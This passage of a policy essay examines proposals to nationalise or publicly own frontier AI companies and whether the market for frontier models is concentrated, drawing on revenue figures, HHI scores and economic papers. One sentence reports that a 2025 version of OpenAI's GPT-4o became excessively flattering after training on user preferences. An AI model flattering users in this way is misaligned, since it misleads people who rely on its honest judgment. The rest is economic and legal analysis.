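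A rule giving the public 5 per cent of a company would be very close to a tax. The federal government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits, which works much like a large non-voting stake. Five per cent of what is left after that tax is about 4 per cent of the original profit, so the shares would bring in roughly as much, over time, as raising the company's tax rate from 21 to 25 per cent. Shares are harder to avoid by moving profits abroad, and they gain value before a company earns anything. But a higher tax rate would also reach companies not yet founded, and it would not leave the government holding a list of favoured firms.

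## The case for public ownership and publicly provided models

Under Senator Sanders's bill, the public would own half of each AI firm, but the firm would still have to earn a return for the owners of the other half. Some writers want to remove the need to earn a return by having public bodies run the models. They disagree about whether the government should take over existing companies or build a public service alongside them, and about whether it has to wait for the companies to fail.

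### Schneier and Sanders on a market collapse

In August 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed a conditional government takeover in their essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

1. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear, so a company has little time to earn its money back.
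2. The best models perform much alike, which holds prices down. Open-source and Chinese developers are only a few months behind and give their models away, while business customers are learning to use less.
3. Even without the cost of training, selling the service may never pay, because customers can run many free models on their own machines.
4. If investors decide that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot produce a growing return, the companies will collapse.
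5. Their staff and products are still useful to a great many people, who would lose something if the companies disappeared.
6. The United States should therefore take them over and run them for the public.

Schneier and Sanders also consider returning OpenAI to its non-profit roots or moving both companies into universities. They prefer public agencies because Congress could oversee them. Such agencies could publish their models, refuse advertising, train only on properly licensed data and avoid duplicating training runs as competing firms do.

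The fourth step is too quick. A company fails when it cannot pay its bills, which may happen long after investors lose faith in it, or never. Amazon lost more than 90 per cent of its market value after the dot-com boom but did not go bankrupt.

The second step is also in some tension with the fifth. If free models are only months behind, the public would not lose much capability when OpenAI closed, since somebody could run a Chinese open-weight model instead. The reason to save the companies must then be their people and a service that already works.

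### What the companies' accounts show

Anthropic's results don't fit the argument well. Its revenue was $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 1,127 per cent on a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That was more than in the whole first half of the year. Most of the revenue came from customers who pay by the amount of text and code the models process, so any economising by businesses has so far been small compared with the new demand. However, growth slowed during the quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

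Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to computing capacity that the company rented at short notice. The loss was about three cents per dollar of revenue. Operating profit is what remains after the costs of research, training and serving customers, so a company whose service could never be profitable would be unlikely to have made one. One profitable quarter does not show that the business will last, but it is evidence against the third step.

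OpenAI looks much more like the company that Schneier and Sanders describe. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. That loss figure leaves out some costs. The Financial Times put the loss at $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Either way, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its sales pace was flat for two months and that the quarter was running nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and $40 billion next year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge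 to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). At next year's rate, the $11 billion it reportedly raised in November would last a little over three months.

Yet investors have rejected neither company. Stan notes that Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows. OpenAI's valuation has risen since June. Schneier and Sanders, writing in August after SpaceX's new shares had fallen sharply, admitted that they did not know when the crash would come. Their condition has not yet been met, but that does not refute their argument.

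If Anthropic does fail, the cause may be different from the one they expect. Rijo reports that it has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If growth stopped, the company could be selling its service at a profit and still go bankrupt because it had ordered chips for customers it never gained. A government could do more with a business whose service is profitable than with one that loses money on every answer.

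### A laboratory and a utility

Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The part that invents and trains models would become something like a national laboratory, which Congress would fund and supervise. They point out that Congress already manages a research budget of about $200 billion a year and that frontier AI is arguably missing from it. OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 would use more than a fifth of that budget.

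The part that runs the models would become a utility, like a water or electricity company. Local or regional bodies would own the data centres, users anywhere in the country could buy computing from them, and regulators would set fees just high enough to pay for new equipment. The proposal includes this second body because publishing a model does not by itself let most people use it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) observes that open-weight models often "remain inert" because running them takes expensive hardware or a commercial service.

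The utility would be harder to set up than the essay suggests. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, so a government that took it over would acquire rental contracts but few of the machines. It would have to buy data centres, build them or keep paying the cloud companies. Chips also need replacing far sooner than water pipes, so fees would have to cover new ones every few years. The national laboratory would be the utility's largest customer by far. Someone would have to decide each month whether scarce chips should train the next model or answer questions from hospitals and schools, a choice that a private lab's managers now make on financial grounds.

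### Ackerman's case for acting now

The national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalise AI companies without waiting for a crash. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), published on 30 October, he cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and another employee who resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Ackerman does not trust the few people who control these companies, and he thinks outsiders cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to inflate the share price. Some readers thought he was proposing a rescue, and some of them had in mind France's expensive nationalisations of the 1980s. He corrected them three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), writing that the owners "should get nothing".

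Profits make no difference to this argument. If anything, Anthropic's successful share offering strengthens it, because a richer company has more power.

One piece of Ackerman's evidence is weak, though. A bill that Anthropic drafted would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman presents this as permission to kill up to 50 people, but the threshold only determines when regulators could use an emergency power. Courts could still punish smaller harms, unless the bill also shielded developers from ordinary lawsuits.

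The larger difficulty is that danger justifies giving someone the power to stop a model, which a licensing law would do without changing who owns it. To justify public ownership on these grounds, Ackerman needs to show that the companies would defeat or capture any regulator. He has some grounds for this, since AI companies spent heavily on the midterm elections, but a government that they can influence enough to escape regulation would be unlikely to expropriate them either.

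He proposes using the Defense Production Act. A year earlier, in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an issue of his newsletter Forever Wars, he suggested that the government use its leverage in a crash to impose contract prices just short of confiscation and to put companies into receivership, under a manager appointed by the government or a court. The armed forces would have operational control of the data centres, which is odd given his fear of how deeply AI has entered the security services.

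### Seizing a company and buying a bankrupt one

The main obstacle to a president who wants to seize an AI firm is the Supreme Court's ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Congress had not given him this power and had declined to include it in a labour law five years earlier. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, did allow seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them.

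Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so the legal basis for Ackerman's proposal is weaker now than when Truman lost the steel seizure case in 1952. Ackerman knows this, and hopes that Congress will restore the power or that courts will defer on national security. The Selective Service Act still lets the president take possession of a plant that refuses a compulsory military order, but nobody has tested whether this covers a software laboratory.

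*Youngstown* restrains presidents who act without Congress, but it does not stop Congress from passing a law to nationalise OpenAI. The Fifth Amendment does not forbid nationalisation either, but it requires both the president and Congress to provide "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts normally set this at what a willing buyer would have paid at the time. At Anthropic's first closing price and OpenAI's latest valuation, the two companies would cost nearly $3 trillion, more than half of what the federal government collects in a year. Officials could not lower the price by announcing the takeover and waiting for the shares to fall, because courts disregard changes in value that the government's own project causes. Ackerman's price of zero would therefore be possible only if the companies were already worthless or the courts changed their interpretation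 of the Constitution.

Waiting for insolvency, as Schneier and Sanders propose, largely avoids the problem of price. A bankrupt company can sell its business under a judge's supervision. Creditors share the proceeds in a fixed order, and shareholders come last and usually get nothing. The government is a buyer, so it takes nobody's property. General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009, and about 40 days later a new company, majority-owned by the Treasury, had bought the parts worth keeping. The old shareholders received nothing. A buyer can also leave unwanted contracts behind, so a public laboratory would not have to take on Anthropic's $895.4 billion of computing commitments. The suppliers would claim damages from what remained of the old company.

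A forced transfer can lead to a long dispute over price, even when the company is bankrupt. In 1976, Congress moved the lines of Penn Central and other failed railways into a new public company, Conrail. The owners disputed the price for years, and Penn Central's estate eventually received about $2.1 billion.

The Treasury bought its stake in General Motors with money from the fund Congress created in 2008 to rescue banks, and no comparable fund exists for AI. Nor does any agency have special authority to take over failing AI companies. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can close a failing bank on a Friday and reopen it under new ownership on Monday, but only because Congress gave it that power over banks. A plan to take over AI companies as they fail would need similar legislation beforehand, when the companies could still afford to lobby against it.

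### Who gets the money

Many people on the left see any such plan as a bailout. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that one has already begun, through government investments in AI companies, tax subsidies for data centres and help with foreign sales. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shares this worry but concludes that if taxpayers do have to rescue the industry, they should at least own it.

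Schneier and Sanders rule out a payout for executives and investors, and a purchase in bankruptcy would mostly avoid one. But creditors would still be paid, and an AI company's creditors include cloud providers that are also shareholders. A government that bought Anthropic's business would indirectly pay Amazon and Google. The risk of a true bailout is greatest before bankruptcy, when officials can still persuade themselves that a loan will be enough.

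AL, a reader commenting on the essay, objected more simply that if the companies fail, "someone will buy the pieces." This is probably right, and it gives Schneier and Sanders a better argument than some of their own. The most likely buyers are Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which already supply the laboratories with computing power and could use their models immediately. Antitrust authorities tend to be lenient about a merger when the alternative is closure. A public bid could therefore keep a laboratory independent of the cloud companies, which would be valuable even if the laboratory never made money.

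A second Jacobin article, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), objects that a change of owner does nothing for workers, because the technology exists to make their labour cheaper. This objection is especially serious for the August plan. A programmer who loses work to a public coding agent is no better off than one who loses it to a private agent. And since the government would step in only after the company had proved unprofitable, there would be no profits to compensate either of them.

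### Who would stay

Schneier and Sanders want a public laboratory to pay in line with the civil service, and they accept that people who dislike this can leave. The ordinary federal pay scale ends a little below $200,000, while leading AI researchers earn millions. OpenAI's board crisis of 2023 showed how quickly staff can organise to leave. If models go out of date in months, as Schneier and Sanders say, a public laboratory that lost its best people would soon own very little of value.

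How many employees would leave depends on the kind of crash. If the whole industry collapsed, few firms would be hiring at the old salaries, and a secure public job might look attractive. If OpenAI failed while Google and Anthropic prospered, which the latest accounts make easier to imagine, those two would hire whomever they wanted on the day of the announcement.

The national laboratories offer a partial solution that the essay overlooks. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories and employ the scientists there, so federal pay scales do not apply. A public AI laboratory run this way could pay much more than a government department, though still less than Meta can. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, doubts that money alone would be enough. Responding to another public AI plan, proposed in *The national security case for public AI*, he calls it simplistic to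 think that the government can "invest" its staffing problems away.

### Slower work and remaining rivals

Jeremy Nighohossian, the economist who opposed a public option in the Washington Examiner, predicts that a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished. He expects legislators to fight over which district gets the data centre. Future administrations might insist on union staff or American-made equipment, much as officials attached extra conditions to the CHIPS Act subsidies for chip factories. Thierer makes a similar but more general argument for the R Street Institute, citing OECD studies which found that politically motivated interference makes state-owned companies less efficient.

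Schneier and Sanders would not see all of this as a loss. They want to limit the resources used for training and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence, which they consider fanciful. A public laboratory might well do useful work at that pace, but it would not slow anyone else down.

Google can pay for its models with revenue from search advertising, and Meta with revenue from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so both might survive a collapse that ruined OpenAI. The Chinese laboratories would also keep operating. A government takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic would remove two large competitors from the private market without ending private control of frontier AI. The government would then run one service among several, which it could try to do without buying a company.

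### The public option

In a New York Times column of 31 May, reprinted as *There's something else we should be worrying about*, Ezra Klein suggests that perhaps at least one frontier-level model should be under direct public control. Most AI capacity would stay in private hands. The government would buy computing time for universities and public agencies, which cannot match Goldman Sachs's spending on it. It would also promise to buy solutions to problems that few companies find profitable, such as treatments for rare diseases, and would pay for new datasets. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on a database that the National Science Foundation had supported since the 1970s.

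Schneier had long favoured something similar. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, he compares a public option to roads and the postal service, and proposes it as a counterweight to private AI rather than a replacement. In June, he and Nathan Sanders preferred it to the senator's plan for a 50 per cent stake. They want public institutions to develop and operate models "under democratic control", in the words of the Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026). Their August essay is thus best read as a plan for a crash, and the public option as their plan for ordinary times.

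A government can create a public option without seizing a private firm or waiting for one to go bankrupt, and customers don't have to use it. Whether it would put pressure on private firms depends on its quality. A model two years behind the best could help people with their taxes, another of Klein's suggestions, but it would be unlikely to force Anthropic to lower the price of a coding agent.

Matching the frontier firms would be expensive for a public developer. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply that it spent about $17.5 billion in the third quarter, nearly twice the National Science Foundation's annual budget. A public developer with fewer customers would need much less. Schneier writes in *Build AI by the People, for the People* that a government does not have to own the whole supply chain, so it could rent chips as private laboratories do. Renting would make the public developer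 depend on the cloud companies it was meant to counterbalance, at least until it had its own data centres.

### What Switzerland, Spain and Singapore have built

Schneier and Sanders mention three countries that already run public AI laboratories. All three have produced working models on budgets that are tiny compared with those of American AI firms.

| | Switzerland | Spain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
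| Model | Apertus, 70 billion parameters (September 2025) | ALIA-40B, 40 billion parameters (January 2025) | SEA-LION version 4, 27 billion parameters (August 2025) |
| Public money | About 20 million francs, plus computing time | About €150 million for the supercomputer, which has many other users | S$70 million for the national language-model programme |
| Computing | Alps, with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips | MareNostrum 5, with 4,480 Nvidia chips | 256 rented Nvidia chips for an early 7-billion-parameter model |
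| Languages | More than 1,000 | 35 European languages | Mainly those of Southeast Asia |

Apertus is the most ambitious. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published its training data and methods along with the model, and they removed material from websites that had asked AI developers not to collect it, including material collected before the request. This provides much of the openness that Schneier and Sanders want, though excluding people who object is a weaker standard than obtaining a licence from everyone else. On six basic tests of language and reasoning, Apertus averaged 67.5 per cent, compared with 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, but Llama was by then 14 months old and Apertus was weaker in mathematics and programming.

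The Barcelona Supercomputing Center built the Spanish model from scratch, with particular attention to Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. The first release could only continue a text, and a version that followed instructions came about a year later. The government chose two early uses, an internal assistant for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure. These uses are close to what Klein has in mind and don't require the world's best model.

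Singapore's SEA-LION programme began by training its own small models. Later versions start from open-weight models by Meta, Google or Alibaba, which the programme trains further on Southeast Asian languages. Version 4, which is based on Google's Gemma, led all open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on a test of the region's languages when it was released, though the programme runs that test itself. Building on other people's models gives small countries good results for little money, but their models can improve only as long as companies elsewhere keep publishing new ones.

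These programmes are good evidence that public institutions can train competent models. None has had the means to try to keep up with OpenAI, so they provide little evidence about whether a public institution could. Training Apertus took roughly three months on 4,096 chips, which would cost about $22 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour. A hundred times as much computing would cost $2.2 billion, which OpenAI spends in less than three weeks.

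## Is the market for frontier models concentrated, and will it stay so?

Schneier and Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if competition ruined them. Supporters of antitrust enforcement worry instead that a few companies will soon face too little competition. Thierer opposes both remedies because he expects rivals and new entrants to keep the leaders in check. All three positions depend on forecasts about the same market. That market is very probably already highly concentrated by revenue, but a different firm became the largest in 2026 and the followers are only months behind.

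### What the concentration figures count

The HHI adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. In 2023 American agencies lowered their threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800, so even a market of five equal firms is now above it. In a market above the threshold, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger between two of the five firms would raise it by 800.

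For AI, the concentration score depends heavily on what a researcher counts. Four of the figures below come from Akimitsu. The others come from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which counts business relationships between organisations, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which tracks the market for model services.

| What the index counts | Period | HHI | Same score as |
|---|---|---|---|
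| Relationships among 1,204 organisations that work on models | 2026 | about 360 | 28 equal organisations |
| Models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 equal developers |
| Use through the OpenRouter platform | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 equal providers |
| Sales of cloud computing | 2025 | 1,410 | 7 equal firms |
| Model services | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 5 equal firms |
| Models released, by country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 2 equal countries |

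A count of releases gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as the one behind ChatGPT, so a company that publishes ten models in a year looks ten times as large as a company that publishes one far more successful model. The 2025 count also uses a broad definition of the frontier, covering 164 models. The score of 490 is good evidence that many organisations can build a capable model, but customers do not have twenty equal suppliers.

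Counting relationships has a similar weakness. The index is only 360, even though the best-connected tenth of the organisations account for about 85 per cent of the relationships. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* warns that weighting the relationships by revenue would probably show more concentration.

The score of 5,539 for countries comes from a partial year with only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce this score, and moving two models from the leading country to the next would lower it by about 600 points. The last full year, 2025, is more reliable. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones released 68, which puts the score a little above 4,000. China and the United States clearly dominate, but that matters more for geopolitics than for prices, because the laboratories within each country compete with one another.

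OpenRouter lets software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Its largest provider accounts for 19 per cent of usage, and every other provider accounts for less than 16 per cent. Chinese open-weight models make up about two-thirds of usage. These figures probably make the market look less concentrated than it is, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and the figures exclude people who subscribe to ChatGPT or buy Claude directly.

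Computing capacity limits who can train and serve the next models, whichever models people use today. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 63 per cent of the cloud market. Their share is only a rough guide to AI capacity, since cloud sales include ordinary business computing and leave out the data centres that companies such as Meta run for themselves.

The concentration score for model services has fallen by more than half since early 2023, when it was 4,558. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13 per cent within 18 months. The four largest firms still held 81 per cent, down from about 95 per cent. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls the result "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration but not under the present, lower one.

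### Revenue in late 2026

Anthropic was selling at a rate of about $81 billion a year on 31 October 2026, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's rate was about $50 billion at the end of November. On these figures, Anthropic has about 62 per cent of the two companies' combined sales. Its rate was only $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

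Calculating the full index would require sales figures for Google, SpaceXAI, the Chinese laboratories and every other firm, all counted the same way. But the squares of Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares alone keep the index above 1,800 unless the other firms together sell more than $93 billion a year. If one of those firms were large, its own squared share would push the index up again. The market is therefore very unlikely to fall below the 1,800 threshold when measured by revenue.

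Revenue figures can also be unreliable. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected the usual estimate for OpenAI in October. The old figure of $70 billion would give OpenAI 46 per cent of the two companies' combined sales instead of 38. The two may also count sales through cloud companies differently.

Revenue figures also exclude models that people use for free. A bank that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers pays the developer nothing, but its ability to do so limits what Anthropic can charge. Among open models, concentration has fallen. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that Google, Meta and OpenAI once dominated downloads, but developers outside the top 20 have since raised their share from 20 per cent to more than half. A downloaded model may be used heavily or not at all, so these shares do not measure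 use.

### Training costs and natural monopoly

In 2023 GPT-4 had no close rival. OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sold it, together took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, while Google took 7 per cent. *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, an early Brookings paper by Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek, described forces that favoured natural monopoly. But by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

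Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described fierce competition but thought the market might still tip towards one or a few firms, as many digital platform markets had. The possible causes they named were economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data, and customers' inertia. *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), uses a similar list and adds sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it fails, and a homogeneous product, which customers would be equally happy to buy from any seller.

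In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the market at a lower total cost than two firms could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give rough figures for a leading laboratory in 2025: $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to serve customers, and more than $10 billion in revenue. On these figures, one firm would spend $6 billion to supply this market, and two firms that split the customers would spend $7 billion because each would have to train a model.

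Strictly speaking, a market with these figures is a natural monopoly, but a second training run adds only a sixth to the total cost. If competition did not lower prices, $10 billion of revenue could pay for five separate runs before any firm lost money. Goldstein and Salib are right that the absolute cost of training matters less than its size relative to the market. They also point out that adding a second firm may not raise the total cost once the first has run out of capacity, which is a realistic limit for a service that uses so many chips.

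That ratio can change quickly. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) gives estimated training costs of about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4, and $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that spending on computing for frontier models had grown about 3.1-fold a year, but they could not tell whether these costs or the market would grow faster.

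So far the market has kept up with the cost of training. You and Bye calculate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. But if revenue only doubled each year while the cost of training kept growing at its old pace, the market in the example, which has room for five firms, would have room for three after one year, two after two years and one after three. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, notes that Anthropic warned in its own filing of a possible sharp slowdown. Slower growth could therefore concentrate the market more than any strategy the leading firms adopt.

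A large customer base also helps a firm recover its training costs. Across the models in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, doubling the training cost was associated with a price only about 35 per cent higher, which the paper attributes to firms spreading the cost over more users. A rival with the same training costs but fewer users would have to charge more or accept a loss.

Sunk costs deter entrants somewhat less than their budgets suggest. A model that is outdated in months has little resale value, but an entrant can sell its chips or rent them out.

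Economies of scope are harder to judge. One general model can edit text, plan holidays and check code, so its developer spreads the cost of training over more products than a specialist sells. However, Grogan notes that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's initial training than for GPT-4.5's, and got more of GPT-5's ability from later training. If skills for particular jobs come increasingly from this later stage, specialists have a better chance of competing, though the largest laboratories can afford more of that training too.

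### User data, switching costs and differences between models

Network effects make social media services hard to leave because people use the ones their friends use. But a ChatGPT subscriber gains almost nothing directly when a neighbour subscribes. Any network effect in AI would have to work through data, if having more users gave a laboratory better training material and so a better model.

Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that user data was not the main source of improvement in models. Goldstein and Salib argue this more strongly, because laboratories now improve models largely through reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever worked. Progress depends on good problems and virtual environments, which a laboratory can build without any customers. Too much training on users' preferences can also do harm, as OpenAI found in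 2025 when a version of its GPT-4o model became excessively flattering.

The argument is weaker for agents that do long, messy jobs. An insurance office is hard to simulate, and a company with thousands of such customers learns where its agents fail. Goldstein and Salib concede that human guidance may matter again in work such as an electrician's. They doubt that the volume of user data would be the scarce input, but nobody has much evidence yet.

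Switching costs look more durable. *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, a paper by the consultancy Fideres, argues that the best model rarely keeps its lead for long, while what a business builds around a model is much harder to move. Employees learn one system, and programmers connect it to payroll, customer records and internal rules. In the two-period economic model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a business that adapts one developer's AI model in the first period gains experience that makes the same model cheaper to adapt in the second, which favours the incumbent over an entrant.

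Suppose a bank would spend $500,000 to move to its current supplier's next model and $3 million to adapt a rival's model. The rival would then have to offer a product worth $2.5 million more to the bank to be equally attractive.

Anthropic's rise is weaker evidence against this than it first appears. OpenAI's annual rate of sales grew from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, so most of Anthropic's gains must have come from new spending rather than from customers who left OpenAI. OpenAI's early lead did not secure that new spending, but we still don't know how easily a large customer can switch once it has rebuilt its work around one supplier. Coding agents may make switching easier, since they are good at rewriting software connections.

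Differences between products make a single winner less likely. If some people prefer Claude for programming and others prefer ChatGPT for mathematics, several firms can survive. But customers with strong preferences will also accept higher prices. In November 2024, however, the models were close substitutes. Korinek and Vipra calculated from a public ranking that users would prefer the top model's answer to the runner-up's only about 55 per cent of the time.

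### How closely rivals follow

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, which matters to customers who cannot use Chinese models. The gap also varies by task. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

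Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why trailing developers can stay close to the leaders. Better methods have halved the cost of reaching a given level of ability about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost around $350 million a year from now. Each further improvement also takes a disproportionate increase in computing power, so a developer that accepts a slightly worse model saves most of the expense.

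Their example is V3, which DeepSeek trained in 2024 for just over $5 million. It easily beat the original GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. The $5 million excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. A follower can use DeepSeek's published methods without repeating that research, but a company that wants to reach the frontier first has to pay for its own.

Grogan goes further and concludes that training large models gives no lasting advantage. Grogan's paper, which appeared in March, predicted that companies building applications would displace the laboratories, but evidence from the following months counts against this. Anthropic's sales grew ninefold between the end of 2025 and October, although customers could download a model only a few months behind in ability for free. Some customers were paying for convenience, but many evidently valued that lead.

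Customers have a reason to prefer the best model, even when its lead is short. If the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR estimates, a model with a three-month lead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its nearest rival can. The same lead in months is worth more when progress is faster. The open-weight gap therefore shows how soon a monopoly over a particular ability would end, but not how much a firm can charge in the meantime.

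Prices for frontier models have fallen. In 2025 OpenAI launched its o3 model at $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), and a few months later it charged $1.25 for the stronger GPT-5. These cuts are weaker evidence of competition because costs fell too, and even a monopolist gains by charging less when its costs fall. Profits are better evidence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI yet earns the profits expected of a monopolist, though both may be giving up profits now to win customers they can charge more later.

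The lead has also changed hands often. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI could each plausibly claim to have the best model at some point since 2023, and xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But the same four companies headed the ranking that Korinek and Vipra consulted in November 2024, and three of them still lead today. All the leading American and Chinese developers were in business by the end of 2023. These developers compete fiercely, but there is much less evidence that a newcomer could now join them.

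Goldstein and Salib think that this degree of concentration may be close to ideal. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that firms innovate most when they face strong competition but can still earn a temporary profit from a better product. A laboratory that stays ahead for six months earns such a profit, which its followers then compete away. Goldstein and Salib would therefore leave even a natural monopoly alone for now. They oppose regulating it like an electricity company for much the same reason as Thierer, which is that officials would have to choose in advance. Their argument is persuasive as long as followers keep catching up.

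Competition of this kind would not make the leading firms weak. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045 that have automated 6 per cent of a much larger world economy and each take in $10 trillion but keep only 1 per cent as profit. They would have little power over prices but would be enormously important to everyone else. A supplier with less competition, such as a chipmaker, might collect the profits instead.

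### What could widen the gap

Public comparisons leave out models that the laboratories keep to themselves. If the best internal model were six months ahead of the best public one, followers who seemed three months behind would be nine months behind. They would also find it harder to catch up, because they could not train their own models on the internal model's answers, a technique called distillation.

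A strong internal model can also speed up the research that produces the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and think it could let one laboratory steadily widen its lead, as long as further progress does not become too difficult too quickly. Suppose a laboratory starts three months ahead of a rival and its AI lets it work 1.5 times as fast. After a year, it is nine months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. If the rival's AI helps it just as much, the lead does not grow.

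AI-assisted research leads to monopoly only if one laboratory gains much more from it than the others. Anthropic and OpenAI both have strong internal models, so for now a more likely result is two or three firms well ahead of the rest. Korinek and Vipra suggest weakening the feedback loop between better models and faster research by giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' best tools. This would be dangerous when the laboratories are withholding those tools for good safety reasons.

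Limits on chips would mainly hold back the Chinese companies that supply the best open-weight models. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres overseas. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to this computing power entirely. A developer that is three months behind at release falls further behind until its next release, so Moonshot's average gap would grow even if its new models were no further behind at release than before. Limits intended to preserve America's lead over China could therefore give American laboratories more power over their customers.

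Shortages of computing and electricity inside America also favour the incumbents. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, nearly all of them for computing. One firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, and the risk of foreclosure by such suppliers adds to the problem of shortage. Electricity may be a tighter limit still. A start-up can raise money in weeks, but it cannot use that money to shorten the wait for new power. Akimitsu reports that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a connection to the grid, compared with less than two in 2008.

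Some of these shortages may ease, since Nvidia's high profits attract competitors and Google already designs its own chips. Efficient training also reduces the need for computing power. If shortages persist, though, the market could remain an oligopoly even while model prices fall and the ranking of the leading firms keeps changing.

### What to measure next

The most useful single measurement would be the gap between open-weight models and the best internal models, rather than the best public ones. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could measure it without publishing anything dangerous. A stable gap of a few months would support Goldstein and Salib. A gap growing towards a year or more would support the fear of a feedback loop, especially if one laboratory was also pulling ahead of its closed rivals.

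Revenue shares will be more informative when growth slows, because firms will then have to win more of their sales from one another. If Anthropic kept more than half of the market for two or three years while rivals offered models as good or better, switching costs would be the likely explanation. If large companies' spending records showed that most of them moved a good part of their work to a better model within a few months of its release, worries about lock-in would look exaggerated.

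Regulators could also watch what happens when a leading firm raises its prices. If the firm charged 10 per cent more for the same service while its costs were steady, and lost few customers, it would have shown market power whatever its share. A new competitor would best support the opposing view that the market is open. A company founded after 2023 that reached the frontier without money from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia would be better evidence than another change of leader among the present firms.

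## What security experts add to the argument about concentration

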